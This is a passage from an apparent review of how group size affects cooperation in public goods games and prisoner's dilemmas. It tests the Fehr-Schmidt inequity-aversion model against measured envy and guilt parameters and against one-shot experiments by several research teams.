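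In the three-player treatment, only 23 percent of Wolff's participants were unconditional free riders, compared with 60 percent in the calibration. About a fifth of the groups had equilibria with contributions ranging from nothing to at least 80 percent of the endowment. Wolff concludes that the usual collapse of contributions by the end of repeated games is surprising, because many groups could apparently have settled on a more cooperative equilibrium. If he is right, the lack of contributions from most people in the last round doesn't show that their groups had no cooperative equilibrium.

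Wolff's results also fit the single-player prediction. From pairs at γ = 0.75 to groups of three at γ = 0.5, the multiplier stays at 1.5, but the proportion of groups whose only equilibrium is zero contributions rises from 30 to 60 percent. However, when Wolff analysed how people respond to full contributions by everyone else, he found weak evidence of an effect of γ (p = 0.077) and no sign of a separate effect of group size (p = 0.896). Groups of two and three are too close in size for this to be a demanding test of group size.

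### When larger groups do better

The negative effect above depends on free riders being common. Suppose only 5 percent of people are free riders and the rest are conditional cooperators with α = 1.5 and β = 0.5. At γ = 0.75, the conditional cooperators tolerate a free-rider share of 0.25/2, or 12.5 percent. The chance that a random group can sustain contributions from all its conditional cooperators is then as follows.

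| Players | Most free riders the group can tolerate | Chance of sustainable cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 90% |
| 4 | 0 | 81% |
| 9 | 0 | 63% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 17 | 1 | 79% |
| 18 | 2 | 94% |
| 40 | 4 | 95% |

As the group grows, the chance rises and falls in a sawtooth pattern. While the group can't tolerate any free riders, each new member lowers the chance because that person might be one. At ten players, a single free rider is only a ninth of the others, so the group can tolerate one and the chance jumps by 28 percentage points. The jump could equally be placed at nine players, where one free rider is exactly 12.5 percent of the others and contributors are indifferent. The table places it at ten because Proposition 4 requires the share to be strictly below 12.5 percent.

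Overall, the chance that a group can sustain cooperation rises with its size, N. Whether a small group can cooperate depends heavily on who is drawn into it, because a single free rider makes up a large share of the group. In a large group, the share of free riders is usually close to the population's 5 percent. As N grows, the chance that a group can cooperate approaches 100 percent if the population's share of free riders is below what contributors tolerate, and zero if it is above. If groups cooperated whenever they could, an experiment in this population would find a negative effect of group size when comparing groups of four and nine, and a positive effect when comparing groups of four and forty.

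### Whether players know each other's types

In Barcelo and Capraro's Proposition 2, group size has no effect at a fixed γ. In the calculations above, γ is also fixed, but group size has large effects in both directions. The two results are consistent because the proposition describes what one player would do given a belief about the others, while the group calculations depend on which types are actually present.

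Suppose the players in the last example know that 5 percent of the population are free riders but not who they are. A conditional cooperator who trusts the other conditional cooperators to contribute expects 5 percent of the other players to free ride, whether she is in a group of four or forty. This is less than the 12.5 percent she tolerates, so she contributes. In this equilibrium 95 percent of people contribute, whatever the size of the group. Conditional cooperators contribute even in the 19 percent of four-player groups that contain a free rider, where they could not have cooperated if they had known.

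The negative effect disappears in the same way. At γ = 0.5, a conditional cooperator in the 1999 calibration expects 60 percent of the others to free ride but is willing to cooperate only if at most 6.25 percent do. She therefore gives nothing in a group of any size, even in the 16 percent of pairs in which both players would have been willing to cooperate.

The actual share of free riders varies more across small groups than across large ones, but this variation affects choices only if players can observe it. Participants in an anonymous one-shot experiment cannot learn each other's types, so the model predicts no effect of group size at a fixed γ unless their expectations differ with group size. People who play repeatedly in the same group can learn each other's types, and one "bad apple" could then matter more in a small group. In both cases zero contribution remains an equilibrium, so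 specifying exactly what players know does not fully determine the outcome.

### Costly punishment

Envy has the opposite effect when the game has a punishment stage. Suppose it costs a player d dollars, with d below 1, to take one dollar from another player. A contributor who is far enough behind a free rider may pay to narrow the gap.

Fehr and Schmidt's Proposition 5 describes a group with M "conditionally cooperative enforcers", players who have γ + β of at least 1 and a strong enough α, while everyone else is selfish. All players contribute the same amount g. If a selfish player gives D dollars less, each enforcer takes D/(M − d) dollars from him, which leaves him with the same payoff as the enforcers. He would have earned more by contributing g, so he contributes g, and nobody punishes in equilibrium.

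This works only if the enforcers would really carry out the threat. Take a single enforcer who considers taking one more dollar from the free rider. It costs her d. It narrows her gap behind him by 1 − d, which relieves α(1 − d)/(N − 1) of envy. It also puts her a further d behind each of the N − 2 contributors who do not punish, which adds αd(N − 2)/(N − 1). The benefit exceeds the cost when

d < α / [(1 + α)(N − 1)]

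The highest cost at which the threat is credible therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/(N − 1). The free rider is only one of the N − 1 people with whom the enforcer compares herself, so catching up with him matters less to her in a larger group, while each dollar she spends is still a dollar. With M enforcers the condition for each of them becomes

d < α / [(N − 1)(1 + α) − (M − 1)(α + β)]

The threat to punish free riders is easier to sustain when there are more enforcers. An enforcer who held back would be ahead of more punishers and feel guilty towards them, and one who punishes falls behind fewer contributors who don't. But if enforcers make up a constant share of the group, the highest credible cost of taking one dollar from a free rider still falls roughly as 1/(N − 1). The table gives this limit.

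| Players | One enforcer, α = 1 | One enforcer, α = 4 | All but one are enforcers, α = 1, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17 cents | 27 cents | 36 cents |
| 10 | 6 cents | 9 cents | 19 cents |
| 40 | 1.3 cents | 2.1 cents | 5.8 cents |

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, groups of four played with γ = 0.4 and a punishment cost of roughly 20 cents per dollar. Under these conditions, one enforcer with α = 4 or two with α = 1 are enough to sustain cooperation. Under the 1999 calibration, 61.1 percent of random groups have such enforcers, compared with the 2.56 percent that could cooperate without punishment at γ = 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt consider this roughly consistent with the 80 percent of subjects who contributed everything. However, the 61.1 percent figure depends on enforcers being exactly indifferent between contributing and keeping their money when everyone else contributes, because their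 β of 0.6 and the γ of 0.4 add up to 1. If their β were 0.59, nobody in the population would qualify as an enforcer.

Fehr and Schmidt call the effect of group size in this game "ambiguous". Each enforcer finds it harder to meet the condition as N rises, but a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high α. They conjecture that a moderate change in size would leave cooperation unchanged.

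Under Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 calibration, larger groups are much less likely to meet the conditions of Proposition 5 if γ and the cost of punishment stay the same. A lone enforcer's cost limit is always below 1/(N − 1), however envious she is, so no single person can police a group of six when punishment costs 20 cents. Such a group needs three enforcers with α = 4, or five of either kind. The chance that a random group meets the conditions drops from 61 percent with four players to about 5 percent with six and 0.01 percent with ten. These conditions are sufficient for one pattern of punishment, and other patterns might sustain cooperation more often in large groups. But unless punishment becomes cheaper as the group grows, this pattern can explain high contributions in groups of four and almost never in groups of ten.

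## Measured envy and guilt as predictors of contributions

In the Fehr-Schmidt model, the effect of group size depends on how many people have a high β (guilt) and how high those people's α (envy) is. In their 1999 calibration, Fehr and Schmidt took these values from ultimatum games and applied them to public goods games. That works only if a person has roughly the same α and β in both games. Experimenters can check this by measuring each person's parameters in one set of games and observing what the same person does in another.

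### How experimenters measure α and β

Blanco and colleagues worked out a procedure that others have since adopted. To find α, they used an ultimatum game over £20 and had each responder accept or reject every possible whole-pound offer in advance. Suppose she accepts £6 and rejects £5. Her point of indifference lies somewhere in between, and they take the midpoint, £5.50. Accepting that offer would leave her £9 behind the proposer, while rejecting it would leave both with nothing, so 5.5 − 9α = 0 and α = 0.61. For any indifference point s,

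α = s / (20 − 2s)

The measure is imprecise for high values of α. Someone whose lowest acceptable offer is £9 gets α = 2.83, but someone whose lowest is £10 could have any α of 4.5 or more. People who accept every offer get α = 0, although some may like it when a richer person gains.

Measuring β requires a choice in which the player is ahead and nobody can respond. In the modified dictator game, a dictator makes 21 choices. In each, she either keeps £20 and leaves the other person with nothing, or both receive x pounds, with x running from 0 to 20. If she keeps the £20 when the alternative is £11 each but gives it up for £12 each, her indifference point is £11.50. The unequal outcome is worth 20 − 20β to her, so β = 1 − 11.5/20 = 0.425.

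Fehr and Schmidt inferred β from ultimatum offers. Blanco and colleagues avoided this method because an offer also depends on what the proposer thinks responders will reject. In their sample, so many responders rejected low offers that even a selfish proposer who knew the rejection rates would have offered half.

### Four games with the same people

Blanco and colleagues recruited 72 people at Royal Holloway, University of London, and dropped 11 whose choices did not yield a single value for each parameter. The remaining 61 also played a two-person public goods game with γ = 0.7 and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. Nobody learned any results until the end.

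The distribution of α (envy) was close to Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 calibration, but 56 percent of people had a β (guilt) of 0.5 or above, compared with 40 percent in the calibration. The two parameters were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), and 23 of the 61 people had a β larger than their α, which the model rules out.

This violation matters for large groups because the limit of γ/2 on the share of free riders a contributor will tolerate assumes that α is at least as large as β. At γ = 0.75, a person with β = 0.6 and no envy (α = 0) would keep contributing with up to 58 percent free riders among the others, while someone with the same β but α = 1 would stop contributing above 22 percent. The people the model excludes are therefore the ones best able to sustain contributions in a large mixed group.

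In the public goods game the threshold is β = 0.3. Twenty people fell below it and 17 people contributed nothing, so the model looks accurate if one compares only the totals. But they were mostly different people:

| | Contributed nothing | Contributed something |
|---|---|---|
| β below 0.3 | 7 | 13 |
| β above 0.3 | 10 | 31 |

If β were unrelated to contributing, one would expect between five and six people in the top left cell, and there were seven. The 13 contributors with a low β contradict the model, because giving nothing is their best choice whatever they expect the other player to do. The ten free riders with a high β are consistent with it, since they may have expected the other player to keep the money.

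Blanco and colleagues also show that if everyone had known the actual distribution of α and β in the sample, the model would predict no contributions, yet 44 people contributed. In the linear model, only the expected behavior of each other player matters, so the same prediction would hold at γ = 0.7 in a group of any size whose members knew the distribution but not one another's types.

In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second mover decides what to do if the first mover has cooperated, so the second mover does not have to guess the first mover's choice. Cooperating then gives both players £14, while defecting gives the second mover £17 and the first mover £7. The second mover compares 14 with 17 − 10β, so the threshold is again 0.3. The single-player thresholds apply most directly here, because everyone else has certainly cooperated.

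Here β did help to predict individual choices. Of the people below the threshold, 80 percent defected, compared with 54 percent of those above it. But the model predicted that 67 percent of all participants would cooperate, and only 38 percent did. A threshold calculated from dictator choices can therefore overstate cooperation considerably, even when nobody has to guess what the others will do.

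The second mover's decision also correlated more strongly with public goods contributions than β did (0.41 versus 0.13). Blanco and colleagues suggest that contributions depend mainly on reciprocity, the wish to return good treatment, and on whether people expect it from others. Fehr and Schmidt allowed for this in 1999, writing that α and β could also represent a concern with other people's intentions. This interpretation makes the utility function more flexible but the measurements less useful, because a person might need one β for a passive recipient and another for a partner who has just cooperated, and a dictator game measures only the first.

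Fitting a single α and β to everybody's choices in all four games gives α = 0.91 and β = 0.38, close to the calibration's averages of 0.85 and 0.315. The model thus describes aggregate behavior much better than individual behavior.

### Other tests of individuals and averages

Gavassa Pérez (2022), in *Moral Rules and Social Preferences in Co-operation Problems*, ran a larger test that accounted for beliefs by asking 318 Nottingham students how much they would contribute for each possible contribution by one other player. At the γ of 0.6 he used, the model predicts that people with a guilt parameter above 0.4 match the other player's contribution exactly and people below 0.4 give nothing. Beranek, Cubitt and Gächter had earlier tested the model's predictions about such responses, also measuring preferences and responses in the same people.

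The model correctly predicted all four responses for 17.9 percent of Gavassa Pérez's students, compared with 11 percent for pure selfishness. This standard is strict because the prediction fails for anyone who gives more when the other player does but doesn't match exactly. About 80 percent of the students were conditional cooperators in the looser sense, so the model predicts the general pattern well but is poor at predicting who will follow it and how closely.

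He also counted a prediction as a failure if the student's β exceeded their α, which was true of 29 percent of students. A rival model, in which people care about their own money and the money of whoever has the least, makes the same predictions for this game without restricting α. It succeeded for 26.4 percent of students. Dropping the assumption that envy is at least as strong as guilt would therefore raise the Fehr-Schmidt model's success rate here.

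In a regression that also included the other player's contribution and several rival theories, each additional token that the Fehr-Schmidt model predicted was associated with 0.11 more tokens actually contributed, compared with 0.59 for each additional token from the other player. Measured inequity aversion somewhat predicts individuals' contributions, but most of the conditional cooperation in this sample has little to do with it.

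Sturm, Riechmann and colleagues (2007), in *Inequity Aversion and Individual Behavior in Public Good Games*, used people's measured types to form groups. This design is closer to Fehr and Schmidt's Proposition 4 than random matching is, because the proposition concerns particular mixtures of free riders and conditional cooperators.

A Danish study by Hedegaard, Kerschbamer, Müller and Tyran (2021) is more encouraging about individuals. Hashidate cites it as showing that people's preferences over how money is distributed are stable across games and over time. The calibration method requires this stability, but a person with a stable β could still cooperate at a different threshold from the one the model implies.

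Tests that compare averages continue to support inequity aversion. *Guilt and Fairness* (Stringhi, 2026) used a trust game in which a trustor decides whether to rely on a trustee, who then decides whether to share. Among 128 participants, doubling the trustor's initial money cut sharing from 44.1 to 20.3 percent. This fits the model, since sharing with someone who is already richer leaves the trustee further behind. But it doesn't show that the most envious trustees were the ones who stopped sharing.

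### Pooled estimates and the share above the threshold

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) is the broadest summary of measured parameters. It collects 289 estimates from 40 articles and calculates averages that give more weight to precise estimates. In the December 2022 version, the average α is 0.467 (95 percent interval 0.302 to 0.642) and the average β is 0.331 (0.266 to 0.396). The average β is close to that of the 1999 calibration, but the average α is little more than half the 1999 average.

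Estimates of α and β depend heavily on the task. In tasks where earnings also depend on other people's decisions, the unweighted averages are 0.63 for α and 0.11 for β. In tasks where one person alone chooses between allocations, they are 0.12 and 0.31. A public goods game is the first kind of task, so a β taken from dictator choices may be too high for it. That would fit the shortfall in cooperation among Blanco and colleagues' second movers.

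The pooled data also give little support to the model's assumptions about how α and β are related. In 83 of the 140 cases with estimates of both, β was at least as large as α, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Nunnari and Pozzi note that this agrees with Sturm and colleagues' results and with three experiments that Beranek, Cubitt and Gächter ran in Britain, the United States and Turkey. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reported that 68 percent of the people whose choices it analysed had a larger β than α.

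For predictions about cooperation, the share of people whose β is at or above a threshold matters more than the average β. If everyone had the pooled average of 0.331, everyone would match full contributions at γ = 0.75 and nobody would at γ = 0.5. Assuming that every β lies between 0 and 1, the pooled average limits how large or small this share can be. The largest possible share at or above a threshold T is 0.331/T, which occurs if everyone's β is either T or 0. The share is smallest if everyone's β is either just below T or close to 1.

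| Marginal return γ | Threshold for β | Share allowed by the pooled average | Share in Blanco and colleagues | Share in the 1999 calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 11% to 100% | 71% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% to 66% | 56% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0% to 47% | between 11% and 56% | 0% |

The meta-analytic average is therefore very little help in predicting how many people would contribute, and the individual measurements vary between samples. At most a quarter of Gavassa Pérez's students had a β above 0.55, so no more than a quarter would match full contributions at γ = 0.4. Fehr and Charness conclude from the wider literature that purely selfish people are a minority. Most people could still free ride at low returns, because someone with a β of 0.2 has a social preference but is below every threshold in the table.

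### The dispute over the 1999 calibration

The economist Avner Shaked made the sharpest criticism of the calibration in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* (2005). He attacks the claim that Fehr and Schmidt had tested their theory, but leaves open whether the theory is true. In 2010 he and Ken Binmore published a critique in a journal, and Fehr and Schmidt replied in the same volume. Fehr and Schmidt's earlier papers contain partial answers to several of Shaked's objections.

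Shaked's main objection is that ultimatum data are compatible with many distributions of α and β. Fehr and Schmidt picked one and showed that it fitted other games, but some of its values seem to have been chosen with those games in mind. For example, the highest β has to be at least 0.6 to explain high contributions under punishment at γ = 0.4, and below five sixths to explain a market experiment in which five responders competed for one proposer's offer and ended up accepting almost nothing. Fehr and Schmidt chose 0.6. Shaked calculates that choosing 0.84 instead would lower the predicted frequency of the competitive outcome in the market game from 83 to 50 percent. The observed frequency was about 80 percent.

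In the 1999 paper, Fehr and Schmidt describe the exercise as a crude first test of whether the theory could be consistent with results from different games. The objection is much weaker against a test of that kind, because finding one distribution that fits several games does show that the theory could be consistent with them. But Shaked points out that in a later survey they wrote of "quantitatively accurate predictions", which the exercise can't support if the games being predicted helped to determine the parameters.

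Shaked also objects to the pairing of high α with high β. The explanation of punishment requires this pairing, but the ultimatum data cannot establish it. Fehr and Schmidt held that the evidence pointed to a positive correlation, but the only such evidence Shaked could find in their paper was that cooperators did most of the punishing, and that came from the experiment they were trying to explain. The later measurements support him. However, Blanco and colleagues found that people who made generous ultimatum offers also demanded generous ones, so a β inferred from offers, as in the 1999 paper, would probably have been correlated with α.

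The third disagreement is about public goods games without punishment. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that their calibrated model predicts 97.4 percent free riding in groups of four at γ = 0.5. Shaked adds that it predicts 100 percent in the other experiments Fehr and Schmidt collected. The observed figure was 73 percent, and Fehr and Schmidt attribute the difference largely to random error and to people who gave very little. Shaked replies that a theory allowed this much error would be hard to refute. His argument is stronger, because later measurements suggest that the calibration contains too many free riders. It assumes that 60 percent of people have a β below 0.5, compared with 44 percent in Blanco and colleagues' sample.

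If researchers can choose the parameters after seeing the results, the model can never fit worse than pure selfishness, which is the special case α = β = 0. A real test requires them to fix the values beforehand. Fehr and Schmidt later reused their 1999 distribution in work on contracts and incentives, which is better than choosing new values for each game, but that doesn't establish whether 0.6 was the right value for β.

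### How much depends on the value 0.6

Given the rejection rates that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, an equal offer in the ultimatum game shows only that the proposer's β is at least 0.5. If the 40 percent of people who offer half had β = 0.8 instead of 0.6, and nothing else in the calibration changed, they would make the same offers.

At γ = 0.5, the two versions also predict that the same people are willing to match full contributions, since 0.6 and 0.8 are both above the threshold. At γ = 0.3, the threshold is 0.7. With β = 0.6, nobody contributes in a group of any size, so the model predicts no group-size effect. With β = 0.8, 40 percent of people are conditional cooperators. If players know each other's types, a random group of four then has a 2.56 percent chance of being able to sustain contributions, the same as at γ = 0.5 under the 1999 calibration, and the chance is close to zero in larger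 groups.

These chances are small, but the two versions make different predictions about individuals. Deliberate contributions at γ = 0.3, a return that experimenters have used with large groups, would refute the version with 0.6 but not the one with 0.8.

The choice matters in the N-person prisoner's dilemma too. With b = 30 cents and c = 10 cents, a player who expects everyone else to cooperate will also cooperate in groups of up to five if β = 0.6, and up to thirteen if β = 0.8. We therefore cannot determine from ultimatum offers whether the model predicts that cooperation disappears at six players or at fourteen.

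### Parameters measured in pairs

Every game in Blanco and colleagues' experiment had two players, as did Gavassa Pérez's public goods game. More than half of the estimates in Nunnari and Pozzi's collection come from ultimatum games, dictator games or variations on them. Such data can show how much a person dislikes being ahead of one other person, but not how that dislike changes when there are more people to compare with.

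In a pair, the factor 1/(N − 1) in the utility function equals 1, so it makes no difference whether a player averages her leads over the others or adds them up. The dictator who switched at £12 has β = 0.425 either way. In a public goods game with γ = 0.55, the threshold β for contributing is 0.45 if she averages, so she free rides in a group of any size. If she adds, the threshold is 0.45/(N − 1), so she free rides in a pair but contributes in any group of three or more if everyone else does. The same 21 choices therefore imply no group-size effect if she averages and a positive effect if she adds.

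## One-shot experiments that test the prediction

Measurements from pairs do not show how group size affects cooperation, so the direct test is to compare people's choices in groups of different sizes. One-shot games, in which strangers make a single decision and never meet again, suit this test well because players cannot build a reputation, repay a kindness or find out who the free riders are. The model's prediction therefore depends only on a player's own preferences and expectations.

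One-shot games also have drawbacks. Players get no practice, and nothing corrects their mistaken expectations, so experimenters need to ask what those expectations are.

Barcelo and Capraro found no earlier study that isolated the effect of group size in a one-shot game. The public goods experiments they reviewed repeated the game. The two one-shot studies of the prisoner's dilemma changed b or c together with N, and the only study that held both constant repeated the game.

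### Barcelo and Capraro's experiment

The participants were Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market for small tasks, and were paid 30 cents plus whatever they earned in the game. Each person played one game in one group size. Before deciding, participants had to say which choice would earn them the most money and which would earn the others the most, and anyone who answered incorrectly had to leave. Those who cooperated therefore knew that cooperating would cost them money.

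In the public goods game, each player had 10 cents and γ was 0.5. The 62 people in groups of four contributed 3.92 cents on average, and the 66 people in groups of forty contributed 6.91 cents (p = 0.0002). The share who gave nothing fell from 48 to 21 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, with b = 30 cents and c = 10 cents, 41 percent of the 75 people in pairs cooperated, compared with 26 percent of the 78 people in groups of eleven (p = 0.04).

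Larger groups thus cooperated more in one game and less in the other. The evidence for the decrease is weaker. It comes from 31 cooperators in pairs and 20 in groups of eleven, and the drop of 16 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 30 points.

The table compares these results with the 1999 calibration, assuming that everyone expects full cooperation.

| Game | Players | Threshold for β | Willing to cooperate, 1999 calibration | Observed |
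|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 4 | 0.5 | 40% | 31% gave everything |
| Public goods game | 40 | 0.5 | 40% | 61% gave everything |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 0.25 | 70% | 41% cooperated |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 11 | 0.77 | 0% | 26% cooperated |

The 70 percent includes people with β = 0.25, who are exactly at the threshold and therefore indifferent. Without them the figure would be 40 percent, close to what Barcelo and Capraro observed.

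The model correctly predicts that cooperation falls in the prisoner's dilemma, but it does not predict the rise in the public goods game. The calibrated percentages are upper limits, because doubts about the other players can reduce cooperation below them but no expectation can raise it above them. Cooperation stayed within these limits in the small groups but exceeded them in the large groups in both games, so the model also gets the levels wrong.

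A different distribution of β might fit better. At least 26 percent of people would need a β of 0.77 or more, and at least 61 percent would need 0.5 or more. The lowest average β that meets both conditions is 0.37, slightly above the pooled average of 0.33 in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis but inside its confidence interval. But another 18 percent of the people in groups of forty gave part of their money, which in the model also requires a β of at least 0.5. Including them raises the lowest possible average to 0.46, which is outside the interval. The model can therefore fit these contributions only if people feel more guilt than most measurements suggest, or if some contributions were mistakes.

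### Could beliefs explain the public goods result?

Barcelo and Capraro conclude that their prisoner's dilemma results are consistent with the Fehr-Schmidt model and that their public goods results are not. Their Proposition 2 concerns the share of people who would contribute if everyone else did, but their participants had to decide without knowing what anyone else would do. The public goods results therefore contradict the model only if people in groups of four and groups of forty had similar expectations about what others would do, and Barcelo and Capraro did not ask about expectations. They also did not measure α or β, so they could not check whether the contributors were the people with the most guilt.

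Participants in small and large groups may well have expected different levels of cooperation. With γ fixed at 0.5, full cooperation doubled everyone's 10 cents in a group of four but multiplied it by twenty in a group of forty. The instructions used full cooperation as an example, so participants in the large groups read that they could all earn $2. They may have concluded that most people would cooperate.

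The larger sums could also have affected choices directly. In either group, a player who free rides while everyone else contributes earns 5 cents more than she would by contributing. That is a gain of 25 percent in the small group but only 2.5 percent in the large one. Someone who thinks in percentages would find it much easier to resist free riding in the large group, especially when the stakes are so low. Because Barcelo and Capraro used only two sizes per game, we can't tell from their data whether contributions rise steadily with N or only once the possible gain becomes striking.

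The model could explain these contributions only if contributors were very optimistic about how many others would contribute. At γ = 0.5, a player with α = 1 and β = 0.6 contributes only if she expects at least 94 percent of the others to do so. With no envy (α = 0), she would still need to expect 83 percent. The actual share of people who gave everything in groups of forty was 61 percent.

Such optimism is possible in a game that ends before anyone learns the result. Suppose 61 percent of people have a high enough β. If all of them expected nearly full cooperation in groups of forty, but only half of them expected it in groups of four, the model would reproduce the observed shares of full contributors almost exactly. But the difference between the two group sizes would come entirely from people's expectations, which the model does not explain.

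The prisoner's dilemma result is in the predicted direction but has a similar weakness. In a group of eleven, a player in the model cooperates only if she expects at least 88 percent of the others to cooperate, but only 26 percent did. If the players who cooperated were averse to inequity as the model describes, they greatly overestimated how many others would cooperate.

The public goods samples also differed in their share of women, which was 31 percent in the small groups and 51 percent in the large ones. This could be chance, or it could have arisen because the experimenters assigned people to a group size before removing those who failed the questions. Sex differences in cooperation seem too small to explain much of the result, but the imbalance is another reason to replicate the experiment.

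### One-shot experiments that measured beliefs

Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020) came close to testing the prediction in *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*. They recruited 820 people from the same online labor market for a one-shot public goods game in groups of 4, 20 or 40. Each player had 20 tokens and was asked how much they expected the others to give. With γ fixed at 0.4, average contributions were 13.6, 14.1 and 13.2 tokens respectively, and average expectations were 11.5, 11.0 and 11.1. Group size had no significant effect on either.

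The model predicts this result when expectations stay the same. The experiment was also large enough to be informative. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in contributions from groups of four to groups of forty runs from a fall of 10 percent of the endowment to a rise of 5 percent. Barcelo and Capraro found a rise of 30 percent of the endowment, which is well outside this interval.

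In large groups, people gave similar shares of their endowment in the two experiments, 66 percent in one and 69 percent in the other. In groups of four, however, they gave 68 percent in Wu and colleagues' experiment and only 39 percent in Barcelo and Capraro's. The slightly different γ probably does not explain this gap, since people contributed more where the return was lower. Payment may matter more, because Wu and colleagues' participants played for lottery chances, with 20 tokens giving a 1 percent chance of winning $2, an expected value of 2 cents. Wu and colleagues also suspect that less cooperative people were more likely to drop out of their study.

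Gächter and Marino Fages (2023) ran two further one-shot experiments with 2,136 young adults. One compared groups of three and nine at γ = 0.4 and 0.8. Again, group size had no significant effect on contributions or expectations, although the higher return raised both.

Both teams also ran experiments with a fixed multiplier, so that γ shrinks as the group grows. The table gives average contributions as a percentage of the endowment.

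| Experiment | What stays fixed | Players | Threshold for β | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelo and Capraro | γ = 0.5 | 4, 40 | 0.5, 0.5 | 39%, 69% |
| Wu and colleagues | γ = 0.4 | 4, 20, 40 | 0.6 throughout | 68%, 70%, 66% |
| Gächter and Marino Fages | γ = 0.4 | 3, 9 | 0.6, 0.6 | 40%, 43% |
| Gächter and Marino Fages | γ = 0.8 | 3, 9 | 0.2, 0.2 | 50%, 49% |
| Wu and colleagues | multiplier 1.6 | 4, 20, 40 | 0.6, 0.92, 0.96 | 68%, 55%, 64% |
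| Gächter and Marino Fages | multiplier 1.2 | 3, 30 | 0.6, 0.96 | 38%, 36% |
| Gächter and Marino Fages | multiplier 2.4 | 3, 30 | 0.2, 0.92 | 47%, 41% |

With γ fixed, the model predicts no effect of group size, and this does well except against Barcelo and Capraro's result. The model does much worse in the last three rows. Since nobody in the 1999 calibration has a β above 0.6, contributions should disappear in the larger groups whatever people expect. Instead, they fell only moderately or hardly at all. Wu and colleagues found a significant drop in groups of 20 but not in groups of 40.

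Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment, in which 1,132 people gave either everything or nothing, when they combined all the conditions. But most of those participants played versions with punishment or with a chance to choose partners. In the plain anonymous version, cooperation in the two larger group sizes did not differ significantly from cooperation in groups of four (p = 0.60 and p = 0.93), although the threshold rose from 0.6 to above 0.9.

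Optimistic beliefs can't explain contributions at such low returns, and Gächter and Marino Fages have direct evidence of this. Before the main decision, participants filled in a table stating what they would give for each possible average contribution by the others, so they didn't have to guess what the others would give. In the usual version of this method, only one randomly chosen member's table counts towards the payoffs. Each person's table would therefore rarely matter in a group of thirty, so the researchers also tried a version in which every table had a 50 percent chance of counting.

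Using that version with a multiplier of 1.2, they classed 83 percent of people in groups of three as conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more. In groups of thirty, where γ was 0.04, the share was still 79 percent. In the model, a player conditionally cooperates there only if her β, or guilt, is at least 0.96, and no measurement has found a β that high in anywhere near 79 percent of people. Most people's willingness to reciprocate contributions seems to depend far less on the cost of contributing than the Fehr-Schmidt threshold implies. If so, the model's success at fixed γ is weak evidence for inequity aversion, because group size has little effect even when the model predicts a large one.

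### Benefits that level off

Many public goods stop improving once enough people have contributed. For example, a hospital that needs fifty liters of blood does not benefit from a fifty-first. In *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, Capraro and Barcelo (2015) modeled such goods with a game in which each participant joins either Group A or Group B. If k people join Group A, each of them earns 5k cents and everyone in Group B earns 10 cents more. Once ten people have joined Group A, earnings stay at 50 cents in Group A and 60 cents in Group B.

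Joining Group A is the cooperative choice. As long as no more than nine others have joined, a player who joins loses 5 cents and gives each other player 5 cents. This is the public goods game with γ = 0.5, and the threshold for β is 5/(5 + 5) = 0.5. If ten or more others have already joined, she loses 10 cents and nobody gains anything. The threshold is then

**10/(10 + 0) = 1**

Since β must be below 1, no player in the model joins. Joining would relieve a player's guilt by making her payoff equal to those of the other members of Group A, but that relief is worth less to her than the 10 cents it costs.

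A player who expects everyone else to cooperate therefore has a threshold of 0.5 in groups of up to ten and 1 in any larger group. Under the 1999 calibration, the model predicts that the share of players willing to cooperate stays at 40 percent as groups grow to ten players, then drops to zero from eleven onwards.

In larger groups, a player might expect fewer than ten others to join Group A, so that her own choice still helps. But then she also expects many free riders, and at γ = 0.5 no player in the model contributes if a quarter or more of the others free ride. Her choice makes a difference only if at most nine others join, and nine is more than three quarters of the others only in groups of up to twelve. In a group of thirteen or more, joining Group A is therefore a mistake for every player in the model, whatever she expects. Without the assumption that envy is at least as strong as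 guilt, this limit rises only to nineteen. The game thus tests the model more strictly than the ordinary public goods game does, because players' beliefs about others can't reconcile joining with the model.

Capraro and Barcelo had 1,195 people play in one of twelve group sizes from 3 to 100, with about a hundred people at each size. For each additional player, cooperation rose by about 1.9 percentage points up to a group size of 15, then fell by about 0.18 points up to 100. They call this effect curvilinear.

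The location of the peak is uncertain. A regression with a squared term for group size showed no significant curve, so the researchers fitted two straight lines that met at fifteen, the group size with the most cooperation. Choosing the turning point after seeing the data makes both slopes look more reliable than they are. The difference in cooperation between groups of fifteen and ten was also only marginally significant (p = 0.059).

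The slow decline is a bigger problem for the Fehr-Schmidt model than the peak. Cooperation fell gradually between 15 and 100 players, but the model predicts that it would already have dropped to zero at thirteen. Random answers might account for some of the apparent cooperation, since this experiment had no comprehension questions. Capraro and Barcelo point out that random answers would flatten the curve and so could not have created it. But random answers could still look like cooperation where the model predicts none. If a fifth of participants chose at random, about 10 percent would appear to cooperate even if nobody wanted to.

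In *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019) tested the same payoffs with the same people in several group sizes. Volunteers in Spain made one decision every two weeks for eight sessions, without learning any results until the end. The benefit levelled off at ten cooperators for some volunteers, as before, and at twenty for others. These limits are the "critical mass" in the title. Participants also had to answer control questions, which makes misunderstanding less likely, although nobody had to leave for getting them wrong.

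Cooperation increased with group size (p = 0.014), with no sign of a peak. The odds that a person cooperated were about 80 percent higher in groups of 40 than in groups of 5. Pereda and colleagues suggest that the high cooperation in groups of 15 in the earlier experiment may have been an outlier, and that without it that experiment's peak would be broad and centered around 25.

The order of play also weakens this result. Everyone played in groups of forty first and in groups of five last, so a general decline in cooperation over the four months would look like a positive effect of group size. Of the twelve people who changed their choice only once, eight switched from cooperation to defection. Many participants also dropped out, and only 107 of the original 200 made all the decisions used in the main analysis. Dropouts had cooperated about as often as those who stayed, so a loss of cooperators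 probably doesn't explain the trend.

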